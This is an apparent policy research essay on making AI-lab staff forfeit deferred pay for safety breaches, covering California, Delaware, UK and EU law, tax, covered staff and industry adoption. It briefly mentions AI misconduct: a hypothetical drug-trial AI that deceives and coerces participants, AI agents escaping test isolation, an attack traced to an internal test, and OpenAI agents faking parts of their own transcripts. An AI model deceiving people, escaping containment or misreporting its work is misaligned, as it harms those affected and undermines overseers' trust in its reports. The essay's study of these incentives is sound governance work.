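One lab's actions can contribute to harm from another lab's model in ways that no investigator could trace. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model for anyone to download, Chinese labs learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI then rushes out a model that causes harm. He doesn't think a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. A forfeiture panel would have no better grounds for cutting the pay of Meta's staff.

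### If AI changes the value of money

Lab staff may have unusual views about the future. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich within a few years may care little about a payment in 2033. Someone who could earn 50% a year by investing elsewhere would also discount it heavily. But a colleague who expects AI to take most jobs, leaving people to live on their savings, may value money in 2033 more than money today.

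| How she values later money | Yearly discount | Penalty for harm | Penalty for the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first example | 10% | $8,200 | $1.02 million |
| Much less than money today | 50% | $2,400 | $296,000 |
| More than money today | −10% | $18,300 | $2.29 million |

The penalty for the breach stays large in all three cases. But finding the breach quickly doesn't help by itself, because if the lab cancels a 2033 payment in 2029, she still loses only money she would have had to wait until 2033 to receive. The lab should instead cut whatever pay is due next. For the impatient executive, a 50% chance of losing $3 million due in six months is equivalent to losing about $1.2 million today, four times as much as if the money were due in four years.

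Interest on deferred pay would also help. If the pay grew by 10% a year, someone who discounts future money at 10% a year would care about it as much as if it were due today. But interest wouldn't help with someone who thinks money will soon be useless.

Impatience may also make people more willing to take hidden risks. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models fund managers who can look skilled by risking rare but severe losses. In the model, impatient managers are more likely to do this. The proposed remedy is a long-term contract that changes payment dates according to the manager's record so far. Freezing vesting during an investigation is a simple version of this.

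### Forfeiture for near misses and poor security

Since nobody can collect damages after the worst catastrophes, Weil wants courts to punish near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive an equal share of $20 million on top of the $100,000.

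Forfeiture can deter more if it also applies to near misses. Suppose a badly isolated test has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and a 10% chance of letting an AI agent escape without serious harm. If the executive forfeits $3 million only after a disaster, and the lab has a 20% chance of tracing the disaster to her, the threat is equivalent to losing about $400. If she also forfeits the money after a harmless escape, and the lab can trace half of such escapes to her, that figure rises to about $100,000.

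Forfeiture conflicts with the need for staff to report near misses. A lab can reduce the conflict by keeping its promise not to punish honest mistakes that people report promptly, and cancelling pay only when someone hid an escape or knowingly left the weakness that allowed it in place. Poor security is easier to deal with because inspectors can find it before anything escapes. For example, a manager could lose pay for failing to repair a known fault in the test computers by a fixed deadline.

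Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if near misses are rare, since a company may then expect never to be punished. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepted that companies might prevent the small incidents without doing much about the large risk. For example, a team could block the one website its agents had used to escape without isolating the test computers any better. Weil would therefore base the penalty on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

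Penalties for conduct have another weakness, which Weil raises against negligence law. They encourage developers to adopt established precautions but not to look for better ones, and nobody yet knows what rules would make very capable AI safe. This seems right, and it means that the threat of forfeiture can stop an executive from skipping a known test but won't lead her to invent a new one.

### Longer holding periods, insurance and regulation

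For the few people who decide on launches, a lab could hold deferred pay for ten years instead of five, with interest. If ten executives each had $3 million at risk, growing by 10% a year, the lab would owe them about $78 million at the end, which a large lab could afford. But the longer period would do little by itself to deter them. If a launch had a 2% chance of causing harm, each executive's expected loss would be only $60,000, even if the lab could always trace the harm to them. The main benefit is that the lab would still hold the money if it discovered a hidden breach in the eighth year.

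Compulsory insurance could work alongside forfeiture. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it, but weakens the incentive to take care when they can't. An insurer can more easily check whether a nuclear plant has a safety device than how well it trains its operators. At an AI lab, insurers could inspect the equipment, and staff who switched off an alarm or cut a test short could forfeit pay.

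*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making AI developers alone liable for certain catastrophes, up to a limit, much as nuclear operators are. Victims would no longer have to prove that the developer had been careless, but the lab would still have to decide which of its staff were responsible. Weil opposes copying the nuclear limit because he wants developers to bear the risk of the largest losses.

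An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that insurance and compensation funds are based on the assumption that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. For catastrophic harm, it calls for licences, independent tests and the power to stop a launch. It also says executives who carelessly certify a model as safe should be personally liable, with no cover from the company or an insurer. Shavell's 1986 paper notes that the threat of prison can deter people who have too little money to lose, although it is expensive for society to use.

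Regulation would also make forfeiture more effective. If government inspections raised the chance of finding a skipped check from 10% to 50%, the executive's expected loss would rise from about $205,000 to $1.02 million, even if the lab put no more of her pay at risk.

### The harms that remain within reach

Forfeiture triggered by harm can deter when the harm is fairly likely, appears quickly and has an obvious source. The attack on Hugging Face came within weeks of the first warning signs, and OpenAI linked it to its own tests within days of the public disclosure. If an executive ignores a similar warning, there might be a 20% chance of an attack and a 60% chance that an attack would be traced to her. If she would then forfeit $3 million after a year's delay, her expected loss is worth about $327,000 today.

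For rarer harms, the lab has to punish the breach that makes them possible. If someone might use a model to design a biological weapon six years after its launch, the threat of losing pay after the attack will barely deter staff. But the lab can cancel an executive's pay for launching the model without the required biological tests, or for hiding the results. It can also cancel the pay of a manager who knowingly leaves the model's files open to theft, even if nobody steals them.

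Forfeiture can do little about a race in which every lab follows its own rules and each launch pushes the other labs to move faster. It can also do little about a danger that nobody has thought to test for, since staff have no rule to break until someone discovers the danger.

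## Would forfeiture and clawback hold up in law?

A lab that catches an executive skipping a safety check needs a legal right to take her money. Suppose she has $1 million in each of four forms: unvested stock units, a cash bonus due in 2033, vested shares she still holds, and a house she bought by selling other shares. A lab could very likely write terms that let it cancel the stock units, and probably the bonus too. It would struggle to take the vested shares, and even more to recover the money she spent on the house. The obstacles are greatest in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

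No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI lab can make staff forfeit pay on safety grounds. The closest cases involve stockbrokers, shop staff and people who left to join a competitor.

### Unvested equity in California

Sections 201 and 202 of California's Labor Code require an employer to pay earned wages immediately when it dismisses someone, and within 72 hours when someone resigns. Section 221 forbids the employer to take back wages it has paid, and section 219 prevents staff from signing these rights away. Whether forfeiture or clawback is lawful therefore depends largely on when the employee earned the pay.

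The leading case on equity is the California Supreme Court's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). David Schachter, a stockbroker at a Citigroup subsidiary, chose to take 5% of his 1995 pay in company stock, at a 25% discount. If he resigned within two years of receiving the stock, he would lose the stock and the salary he had given up for it. He resigned in March 1996, forfeited 82 shares and sued for the salary. The court agreed that the stock was a wage, but ruled that he hadn't earned it because he hadn't stayed for two years. Seyfarth's *California Supreme Court Upholds IRC §83 Restricted Stock Plans* (2009) describes this form of pay as widely used in technology and finance, so the ruling protects ordinary vesting at many companies.

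By the same reasoning, a lab could make vesting depend on whether the executive carried out the required checks. But Schachter chose to resign, whereas the executive would lose her pay because a panel ruled against her. The court also noted that an employer that dismisses someone without good cause before a bonus is due may owe her at least part of it. A lab would therefore probably lose in court if it invented a breach to avoid paying.

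More of an executive's equity also vests each month, which makes it harder to take back. Financial Express reports that at the end of 2025, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, could exercise 5.76 million options and was waiting for another 8.17 million to vest. About 292,000 vest each month, with a gain of about $24 million at the listing price. If a lab took six months to discover a breach, an executive with an award like Rao's would have vested options with a gain of about $143 million in that time.

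### Deferred cash

In 1982 the California Supreme Court ruled that employees earn vacation pay day by day, so an employer can't cancel it when they leave. Schachter argued that the same rule should apply to his stock. The court disagreed, because vacation pay rewards past work while incentive pay encourages people to stay and work well.

A deferred bonus falls between the two. If a lab tells an executive in March 2028 that she has earned $1 million for her work in 2027, but holds the money until 2033, she can argue that she earned it long ago. The lab would have a stronger case if she had agreed before 2027 began that she would earn the bonus only on the payment date, and only if no breach had come to light. Holding back part of her ordinary salary would be riskier than deferring a bonus, since salary pays for work she has already done.

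California courts also limit how far employers can charge staff for business losses. In 1995 an appeal court stopped the retailer Neiman Marcus from cutting sales staff's commissions to cover returned goods when nobody knew who had sold the goods. But in 2007 the state's Supreme Court let the supermarket chain Ralphs base bonuses on each store's profit, even though accidents and missing cash reduced that profit. The cases differed because Ralphs' staff had no right to a particular sum until the company had calculated their bonuses.

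A lab should therefore promise a bonus of between zero and $1 million, with the safety findings in the formula, rather than promise $1 million and later deduct a penalty. The executive might receive the same amount either way, but the first version looks much more like the Ralphs bonus.

A company could normally add these terms only to new awards. The California Supreme Court said that an employer can change future pay, and that staff who keep working accept the change. But this doesn't let a company change the contract for awards it has already made. Adding a safety condition to the stock units that Anthropic's staff already hold would probably require their consent. The company could offer something in return, such as continued vesting for anyone it dismisses.

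### Vested shares and money already spent

Once the executive's shares vest, she has met the condition for earning them, and section 221 probably prevents the lab from taking them back, but courts have disagreed about whether equity counts as wages. In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with IBM, which wanted a California employee to return more than $900,000 in option gains after he joined a competitor. The court reasoned partly that options were not wages, and a California appeal court said the same about options in 2024, in a dispute with the games company Skillz.

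Schachter's restricted stock, however, was a wage. Wage law may therefore protect an employee with vested stock units more than a colleague with the same gain on options. But if the colleague's contract doesn't allow cancellation, the lab can't cancel her options on the ground that they aren't wages.

The simplest solution is to postpone vesting until the lab has had time to discover a breach. Shares that an executive would have received in 2028 would instead stay unvested until 2033.

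Once an employee has been paid and has spent the money, the lab has the best chance of recovering any of it if she obtained it by deception. McDonald's, for example, sued its former chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, for hiding relationships with employees when he negotiated his departure. He settled in 2021 and returned cash and shares worth about $105 million, so no court decided whether he had to return it all. A lab could bring a similar claim against an executive who faked a test result to obtain her pay, but it would have a much weaker claim against one who had honestly misjudged a risk.

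### Terms that penalise joining a competitor

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it restrains anyone from working in a lawful profession or business. In 1965 the state's Supreme Court relied on this section to strike down a term that ended a retired employee's pension because he had gone to work for a competitor. In 2008 the court rejected the narrower reading of the section that had helped IBM.

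A safety condition that applies equally to everyone doesn't raise this problem, but also cancelling the deferred pay of anyone who leaves for a rival would. A lab should leave that term out, which would also make it easier for staff to leave in protest over an unsafe launch.

Anthropic already has one term of this type. Employees lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic's prospectus gives that stock no economic rights and only limited votes, so losing it is unlikely to keep anyone from changing jobs. The same condition on ordinary shares worth $44 million would be a serious restraint.

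### Forfeiture as a price in Delaware

Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, take a very different view. The investment firm Cantor Fitzgerald withheld money from six former partners who had joined competing businesses within four years of leaving. A lower court called the forfeiture term unreasonable and ordered the firm to pay them $12.5 million, including interest. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in January 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *Delaware Supreme Court Validates Forfeiture for Competition Provision in Unanimous Reversal* (2024).

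The court distinguished forfeiture from a non-compete clause, which forbids someone to work for a competitor. Courts ask whether a non-compete is reasonable because it can deprive a worker of her livelihood. Forfeiture leaves her free to compete, but she loses a benefit that she had agreed was conditional. The court relied on a Delaware partnership statute that favours freedom of contract. Epstein Becker Green's *Free to Forfeit* explains that the court also quoted the principle that people have "a right to enter into good and bad contracts".

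Stock units at an ordinary company therefore remained an open question until December 2024, when the court ruled in a case involving LKQ, a car parts company. LKQ wanted a former manager to return the proceeds of his stock because he had joined a competitor. The court extended its reasoning to a range of agreements, including those for restricted stock units, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Endorses Broad Application of the “Employee Choice” Doctrine* (2024). Littler (2024) adds that repaying a vested benefit gets no stricter scrutiny than losing an unvested one. The ruling is the clearest support in either state for clawing back proceeds from vested shares.

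A safety condition restricts an employee's career less than Cantor's forfeiture term did, so a Delaware court would probably enforce it. But Cantor's partners chose to compete knowing they would forfeit money, whereas an executive who loses $3 million because a panel thinks she was careless has made no comparable choice. She could argue that the panel acted in bad faith, or that the sum is a penalty out of proportion to any harm she caused.

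In Cantor, the Delaware Supreme Court also stressed "the voluntary agreements of sophisticated parties", as National Law Review's *Delaware Supreme Court Enforces Forfeiture for Competition Provision in Partnership Agreement* notes. That description fits a founder better than a new engineer who had two days to sign her offer. Clear triggers and an independent appeal would strengthen a lab's legal case against either of them.

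### When a Delaware company employs Californians

Anthropic, which has its offices in San Francisco, and OpenAI's main company are both incorporated in Delaware. Either could choose Delaware law to govern its awards. But section 925 of California's Labor Code often lets an employee who lives and works in the state reject such a term if her employer made it a condition of employment and it deprives her of California's protections. She can't reject it if her own lawyer helped negotiate it. Since 2024, California has also treated contracts that violate section 16600 as unenforceable regardless of where they were signed.

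Delaware's courts have sometimes applied California law to California employees whose contracts specified Delaware law. In 2015 the Court of Chancery did so in a case about an employee's non-compete. In 2018 the same court held a California executive to Delaware law because a lawyer had represented him.

Both cases came before the Cantor and LKQ rulings, and neither concerned safety. They still suggest that a lab could use Delaware law with the least legal risk for senior executives who have their own lawyers. These executives are also the most likely to control a launch. For everyone else in California, the lab should write terms that are enforceable under California law. Otherwise the lab and the employee may each sue in the state whose law favors them and get different rulings.

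### What changes when a company lists

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10D-1 directed stock exchanges to require clawback policies. The Commission approved the exchanges' versions in June 2023, and companies had to adopt policies by 1 December that year, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Approves NYSE and Nasdaq Listing Standards* (2023). These policies follow the no-fault accounting rule described earlier, cover current and former executive officers, and look back over three financial years.

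Nasdaq's version, Rule 5608, has applied to Anthropic since its listing. It doesn't require the company to recover pay after a safety failure, and it doesn't cover risk evaluators who aren't executive officers. Even after a restatement, the company may not recover much, because the rule covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price. Stock units that vest with time don't count, even though their value rises and falls with the shares. Dario Amodei's 2025 stock units, for example, depended only on continued service and the listing, so the rule wouldn't require Anthropic to recover them after a restatement.

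An older law, section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, goes further in one respect. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must return bonuses, equity pay and profits from share sales for the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts. Only the SEC can enforce it, and a dangerous model wouldn't trigger it unless the accounts were also wrong.

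Federal law can also help a company withhold pay despite California's wage rules. Section 224 of the Labor Code lets an employer withhold wages when state or federal law requires or empowers it to do so. A lab can cite the SEC's rule when it withholds an executive's pay after a financial restatement, but not when it withholds pay under its own safety policy. Congress or California could fix this by requiring or expressly allowing safety clawbacks at AI labs.

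Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, because its founders' special share carries a majority of the vote, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Controlled companies still need the accounting clawback, but they don't need a pay committee made up entirely of independent directors. If Anthropic adopted a safety forfeiture rule, it would have to guarantee itself that forfeiture decisions were independent.

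OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. It filed for a listing in June and was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Until it lists, Rule 10D-1 doesn't apply to it, and any power to cancel or recover pay has to come from its contracts and general law.

### What a private company can do with its shares

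A private company has practical powers over vested shares that a listed one mostly lacks. It may be able to buy the shares back, block their transfer, or exclude the holder from a tender offer. A lab could use these powers to support a safety rule, for instance by keeping an executive's vested shares in custody during an investigation so that she couldn't sell them before the panel decided.

The same powers are easy to abuse. In 2011 a former Skype executive, Yee Lee, discovered that the company could buy back his vested stock at the price he had paid for it, which left him no gain from Microsoft's $8.5 billion purchase of Skype. The buyback term was in a second document that his option agreement referred to. In its 2024 exit papers, OpenAI used access to share sales to pressure departing staff. Both companies could take away most of the value of vested equity without proving that the employee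 had done anything wrong.

Under section 202 of Delaware's corporation law, a company can't impose a new limit on transferring existing shares unless the holder agrees to it or votes for it. But a limit already in place when an employee received her shares can bind her for years.

A lab that wants to use these powers for safety could let only the independent panel apply them, and for no more than 90 days. It should also compensate anyone the panel clears, because otherwise an investigation could punish an innocent person as severely as a guilty one. Suppose the executive misses a tender offer in which she could have sold her shares for $1 million. If the panel clears her but the price has halved by the next sale, the lab should pay her the $500,000 difference.

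A listing weakens this control. Anthropic limits when staff and founders can sell, but these limits only delay sales and don't by themselves let the company cancel any equity. If OpenAI wants safety terms on its existing equity, it would do best to agree them with staff before it lists.

### Tax on money that staff later lose

Forfeiture can also leave an employee with a tax bill for money she no longer has. The US generally taxes restricted stock once the employee no longer faces a "substantial risk of forfeiture". Under tax rules, the chance of losing shares after dismissal for cause isn't a substantial risk, and a remote chance of a safety penalty may not be either.

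Suppose an executive's $1 million of shares vest in 2028, but the lab can cancel them until 2033. She would probably owe tax in 2028, which at a combined rate of 50% would be $500,000. If the lab cancels the shares in 2030, she loses the shares and, unless she can get the tax back, the $500,000 as well.

Section 1341 of the US tax code can give tax relief to someone who repays income that she had seemed entitled to keep. It is unclear whether it would help after a safety breach. Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telecoms company Qwest, paid about $18 million in tax on share gains, then forfeited $44.6 million after a conviction for insider trading. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to refund the tax. An executive who had broken a lab's rules without committing a crime would have a better case, but she would still have to argue for relief.

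The accounting clawback makes no allowance for tax. An executive who received an extra $300,000 has to return all of it, even if she kept only $150,000 after tax. A lab is free to set gentler terms for a safety clawback, such as recovering only the after-tax amount.

Malus largely avoids the problem. If the lab promises in 2028 to deliver shares or cash in 2033, she generally owes no income tax until she receives them, and owes none if the lab cancels the promise first. But the lab has to fix the payment dates in advance. Under section 409A of the tax code, badly designed deferral can cost the employee an extra 20% in tax, plus interest. Freezing her pay during an investigation could break those rules, so the original award should say when a freeze can happen and how long it can last.

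### Staff in the UK and the EU

British law is fairly favourable to forfeiture. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer can deduct money from wages if the contract allows it or the employee agreed in writing beforehand. Shares don't generally count as wages under these rules. In 2023 the High Court upheld a term that required an employee to repay a bonus because he had resigned within three months of receiving it.

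UK courts won't enforce a penalty for breach of contract that is out of all proportion to the employer's legitimate interest. Preventing a catastrophic launch is a strong interest, but it wouldn't justify taking $3 million from someone over a missing signature. Courts also expect employers to use their discretion rationally and in good faith, so a lab would have a stronger case if it gave staff the evidence against them and a chance to reply. These rules matter most for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

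The law differs widely between EU countries. In March 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court struck down terms that cancelled an employee's vested virtual options when he resigned. It reasoned that he had already earned them through his work, much as a California court might. The case concerned an ordinary resignation, so German courts could still accept forfeiture for a serious breach. France bans employers from fining staff, so an employee there could argue that malus amounts to a fine. Banks in these countries operate malus under special rules that don't cover AI labs.

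A lab with staff in several countries would need local versions of its awards. It could keep the same safety standard everywhere but vary how it holds the money. In Germany, for example, it could delay when an employee earns an award, so that it has less need to cancel vested pay.

### Which designs are likely to stand

The table assumes a precise written trigger, an honest investigation and a right of appeal.

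| What the employee has | Design most likely to stand | California | Delaware | What no court appears to have tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | Vesting requires both continued service and no finding of a defined breach | Likely to stand | Likely to stand | A safety condition that an independent panel applies |
| Deferred cash | She agrees before the work begins that she earns the bonus only on the payment date, under a formula that includes safety findings | Probably stands | Likely to stand | Whether she can earn a bonus years after finishing the work |
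| Vested shares she still holds | The lab delays vesting instead, or limits cancellation to proven deception | Doubtful, especially for stock units | Probably stands | Cancelling a Californian's vested shares for a safety breach under Delaware law |
| Proceeds she has spent | The lab recovers the after-tax amount, and only for proven deception | Weak, except for fraud or where federal law requires repayment | Probably stands, if she can pay | Any clawback for an AI safety failure |

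## Which staff to cover, and could one company act alone?

A lab that has written enforceable terms still has to decide which staff they cover. Banks have made similar decisions for years, identifying material risk takers by role, by authority over particular risks, and by pay.

### How the bank rules identify risk takers

EU law on bank pay covers directors, senior managers and the heads of control functions and important business units. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/923* (2021) adds the managers responsible for functions such as finance, legal affairs, human resources, IT and information security. It also adds anyone who can approve or veto a new product, or a loan worth at least €5 million and at least 0.5% of the bank's core capital, whether alone or as a voting member of a committee.

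A bank can't avoid the loan test by dividing authority among many people. If ten lenders can each commit 0.05% of the bank's capital, none of them reaches the threshold alone, but the manager who heads the group does.

The pay tests cover anyone who received €750,000 or more in a year and, at banks with over 1,000 staff, the best-paid 0.3%. A lower threshold of €500,000 applies to people in important business units who also earn at least as much as the average senior manager. A bank can exclude a highly paid person if it shows that her work has no material effect on risk and the banking supervisor agrees. For someone on €1 million or more, the supervisor can agree only in exceptional circumstances.

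The UK relaxed its pay tests for identifying banks' material risk takers in October 2025. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration Instrument 2025* (2025) deleted a fixed threshold of £660,000. Banks now only have to consider whether their best-paid 0.3% qualify, and they no longer need approval to leave someone out. They can also exempt a material risk taker from pay deferral if she earns no more than £660,000 in total and no more than 33% of it is variable.

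### Why pay is a poor guide at a lab

The EU's fixed threshold, about $860,000 at $1.15 to the euro, would work badly at OpenAI, where stock pay averages about $1.5 million. A few enormous awards can raise an average, but average wages alone in OpenAI's London office were above the £660,000 threshold that the UK has just dropped. The EU test would probably cover most of the technical staff and many accountants and recruiters. A lab that wanted to exclude an accountant on $1.5 million would have to show that her case was exceptional, even though such pay would be ordinary there.

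The 0.3% rule has the opposite fault. It would pick out 12 people at a company of 4,000, and 16 at Anthropic. In a year of heavy competition for staff, most of those people might be new researchers with huge joining awards. The rule is based on one year's pay and values each award when the company makes it, so it could miss a security chief who joined in 2021 and holds options now worth $100 million.

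Regulators use pay to decide which staff to cover because they presume that the people who contribute most to a bank's business also affect its risks most. But pay at a lab depends heavily on how scarce someone's skills are and when they joined. Labs could still usefully copy the UK's exemption. An evaluator on a cash salary of £600,000 with no bonus would qualify, so her pay would not have to be deferred for four years.

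### A list based on decisions

A lab would do better to start with the decisions that can make its models dangerous and list the people who take them.

| Decision | Who belongs on the list | Closest bank criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a major training run | Anyone who can approve or stop it | Authority over large loans |
| Using a new model inside the lab | Anyone who allows its use or sets the limits | Approving new products |
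| Releasing a model | Anyone with a vote or a veto | Approving new products |
| Allocating computing power | Managers who divide it between safety tests and other work | Finance and budgeting |
| Security | Managers who protect the model's files and isolate tests | Information security |
| Assessing risk | The head of evaluations and everyone who signs the assessment | Control functions |

Using a model inside the lab also carries risks, which are easy to overlook; the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test. Dario Amodei's legislative outline of 30 November 2026 proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic itself plans to try 14 days. Anyone who could shorten such a wait should be on the list of covered staff.

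Banks can rank loans by size, but the cost of an AI test is a poor guide to its danger. A cheap test of hacking ability may be riskier than an expensive training run for better translation. The lab should therefore list whoever approves tests that give agents hacking tools, whatever those tests cost.

People on the list don't all need the same terms. Suppose a lab with 4,000 staff lists 40 decision-makers and 50 evaluators, a little over 2% of the total. The decision-makers would have deferred pay that they could forfeit, while the evaluators would receive mostly fixed cash. The independent panel that judges safety failures should be able to add names. Otherwise, an executive could hand her formal authority to a deputy who isn't on the list and keep making the decisions herself.

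### Junior researchers and contractors

Covering only decision-makers leaves out junior staff whose work matters a great deal. Suppose a researcher two years out of university writes the code that scores a model's answers during training. A mistake in it could reward the model for concealing what it does, and her manager may not understand the code well enough to notice. Putting her $300,000 of unvested equity at risk for the mistake would be harsh and would probably make her less willing to admit it.

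A lighter rule seems better for junior staff. They would lose pay only for hiding or faking a result, while the manager who approved the work would be responsible for making sure someone had checked it. The lab could also require a second researcher to review any change to how it trains or monitors its most capable models.

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes a different way to reach junior staff, which is to require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would develop its own standards and discipline its members. A rival lab can make up the pay an engineer forfeits, but it couldn't restore her licence. She could also refuse a reckless instruction by pointing out that she might lose her licence if she followed it. However, a profession needs agreed standards of good practice, which AI safety mostly lacks. A rule limited to commercial products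 might also miss a dangerous model that a lab used only for its own research.

A lab's pay rules can't cover outside evaluators, because they aren't on its payroll. Their contracts could forbid them to own shares in AI companies, as the audit rules forbid auditors to own shares in a client. They also need protection if they report a danger. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that gaps in the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act could exclude evaluators whom labs contract to test their models.

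### Work done by AI agents

AI agents increasingly do the work that these rules would cover. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. Agents have no equity or other pay to forfeit, so a pay rule affects their work only through the people who supervise them.

The bank rule on groups of lenders offers a sensible way to treat staff who direct AI agents. Each agent's task may be minor, but a researcher who directs 200 agents may have more effect on a model than many managers do. She should be on the list if the agents' combined work passes the threshold, even if she has no human staff.

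She can't read everything that 200 agents produce, though. If she could lose $900,000 for any error they made, she would reasonably refuse the job or ask for much more money. So the panel should ask whether she limited what the agents could reach, checked a fair sample of their work and stopped them when an alarm sounded. If the lab gave her too little time to check, the executive who set the schedule should lose pay instead of her.

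A person with no equity should sign any risk assessment that AI agents write. Agents lose no money when a launch is delayed, but the lab that wants to launch the model also trains and instructs them, and some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own transcripts.

### What it would cost to act alone

A lab could defer pay for a short list of staff at fairly low cost, even if its rivals didn't. Suppose it defers $900,000 a year for each of the 40 decision-makers and adds enough interest to make up for the wait. If each of them sees a 5% chance of losing the money, another $45,000 a year per person would roughly compensate them, or $1.8 million for all 40. Even if they disliked the uncertainty enough to demand ten times as much, the lab would pay $18 million a year, about 0.3% of OpenAI's annual stock pay. With the same deferral and the tenfold compensation, covering all 4,000 staff would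 cost $1.8 billion a year.

Paying a premium may not be enough to keep the people rivals want most. In 2025 Meta offered as much as $1 billion in rare cases, according to Jacobs, and its hires from OpenAI included Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT. A company that spends on this scale could easily replace $900,000 of forfeited pay.

The 20 or so people who left for Meta were about 0.5% of OpenAI's staff, yet OpenAI responded with retention bonuses. It also dropped its six-month wait for equity and expected its stock pay to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030. A lab under that much pressure may soon drop a pay term that recruits dislike.

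Banks responded to the EU's bonus limit by raising fixed pay, which replaced bonuses they could have cut. A lab might also raise salaries to make up for forfeiture, but this would do less harm because the lab's executive would still have $900,000 at risk.

There seems to be little good evidence on where regulated bankers went when they left. The studies of the UK and EU rules found higher turnover among chief executives, but in the EU it rose mainly at poorly performing banks, which is weak evidence that banks lost their best people. In 2025 three respondents told the Prudential Regulation Authority that needing its approval for retention awards had made it harder to keep staff. The banks among them had an interest in looser rules, but the regulator took the concern seriously and dropped the requirement, even though its rules covered every large bank in the country.

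Competition for staff can also spread good practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. Mowshowitz likes this effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about its importance.

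Competition for recruits could spread protected equity, which makes a job offer more attractive, from one lab to others. Few recruits would reject a rival lab for not having forfeiture, since forfeiture makes an offer worse for them. A lab can therefore adopt protected equity even if its rivals don't, and may gain staff by doing so.

### Who would stay and who would leave

A forfeiture rule may change who works at a lab as well as how they behave. Suppose a careful executive sees a 1% chance of losing $3 million for skipping a required check, and a careless one sees a 20% chance. On average, the rule costs the careful executive $30,000 and the careless one $600,000. If a rival without the rule offers each of them $200,000 less, only the careless one gains by leaving. That move makes the first lab safer but may make the rival more dangerous.

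This works only if careful people trust the panel. If an executive thinks the panel might blame her for someone else's mistake, she could see a 10% chance of losing the money however careful she is, and would then do better by leaving too.

Penalties for harm could drive away the staff who worry most about disaster, even if everyone trusts the panel. Suppose a lab gives two executives notes that pay $3 million unless one of its models causes a disaster. An executive who sees a 20% chance of disaster values her note at $2.4 million, while one who sees a 1% chance values hers at $2.97 million. The more worried executive has more reason to leave, though the lab may need her more. A lab that acts alone should therefore begin with penalties for breaches.

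### Routes to common terms

A statute would be the most dependable way to make rivals adopt the same terms. It could require any lab that replaces a recruit's deferred pay to keep the replacement pay subject to forfeiture, as EU bank rules do. It could also remove the doubts about California's wage law. Most of the leading labs are based in the US, so a federal law would cover most of the employers competing for these staff. Such a law can fail if it leaves the details to several agencies, as Congress did with the Dodd-Frank Act's bank rule, which six agencies have yet to finish. A statute for labs should give the job to one agency and include basic terms that apply until that agency acts.

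An industry standards body could write more detailed rules and update them faster. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who had suggested a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which licenses and disciplines US stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join that authority, and it can bar individuals from the industry. A voluntary body for labs would have less power, since a lab that disliked a pay rule could leave.

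Rubio-Licht quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants a clear allocation of responsibilities and a duty to fix the problems testers find. A published list of decision-makers would help make responsibilities clear, and deferred pay would give the people on the list a reason to take the duty to fix problems seriously.

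Investors could demand the same pay terms from every lab they fund. Suppose a pension fund holds $2 billion of a lab's shares and $100 billion of other assets. A hasty launch that raises the lab's value by 5% would earn the fund $100 million. But if the launch has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that halves the value of the fund's other assets, the fund's expected loss from the disaster is $500 million. The fund should want executives to be careful, while an investor with most of its money in AI might prefer the launch. Investors can't force these terms on Anthropic, because its founders control most of the votes. They may have more influence at OpenAI if it needs to raise more money before it goes public.

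An insurer that covers several labs could require all of them to adopt forfeiture terms. It could charge less to a lab that defers its executives' pay, and refuse to insure those executives against forfeiting that pay. But a lab with reserves as large as Anthropic's can go without insurance unless the law requires it.

The labs could act fastest by agreeing on pay terms among themselves, but that might well be illegal. Under US antitrust law, companies that hire from the same pool of workers count as competitors, and agreeing to fix wages can be a crime. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies over promises not to approach one another's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a class action by employees.

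A safety defence might not help the labs. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

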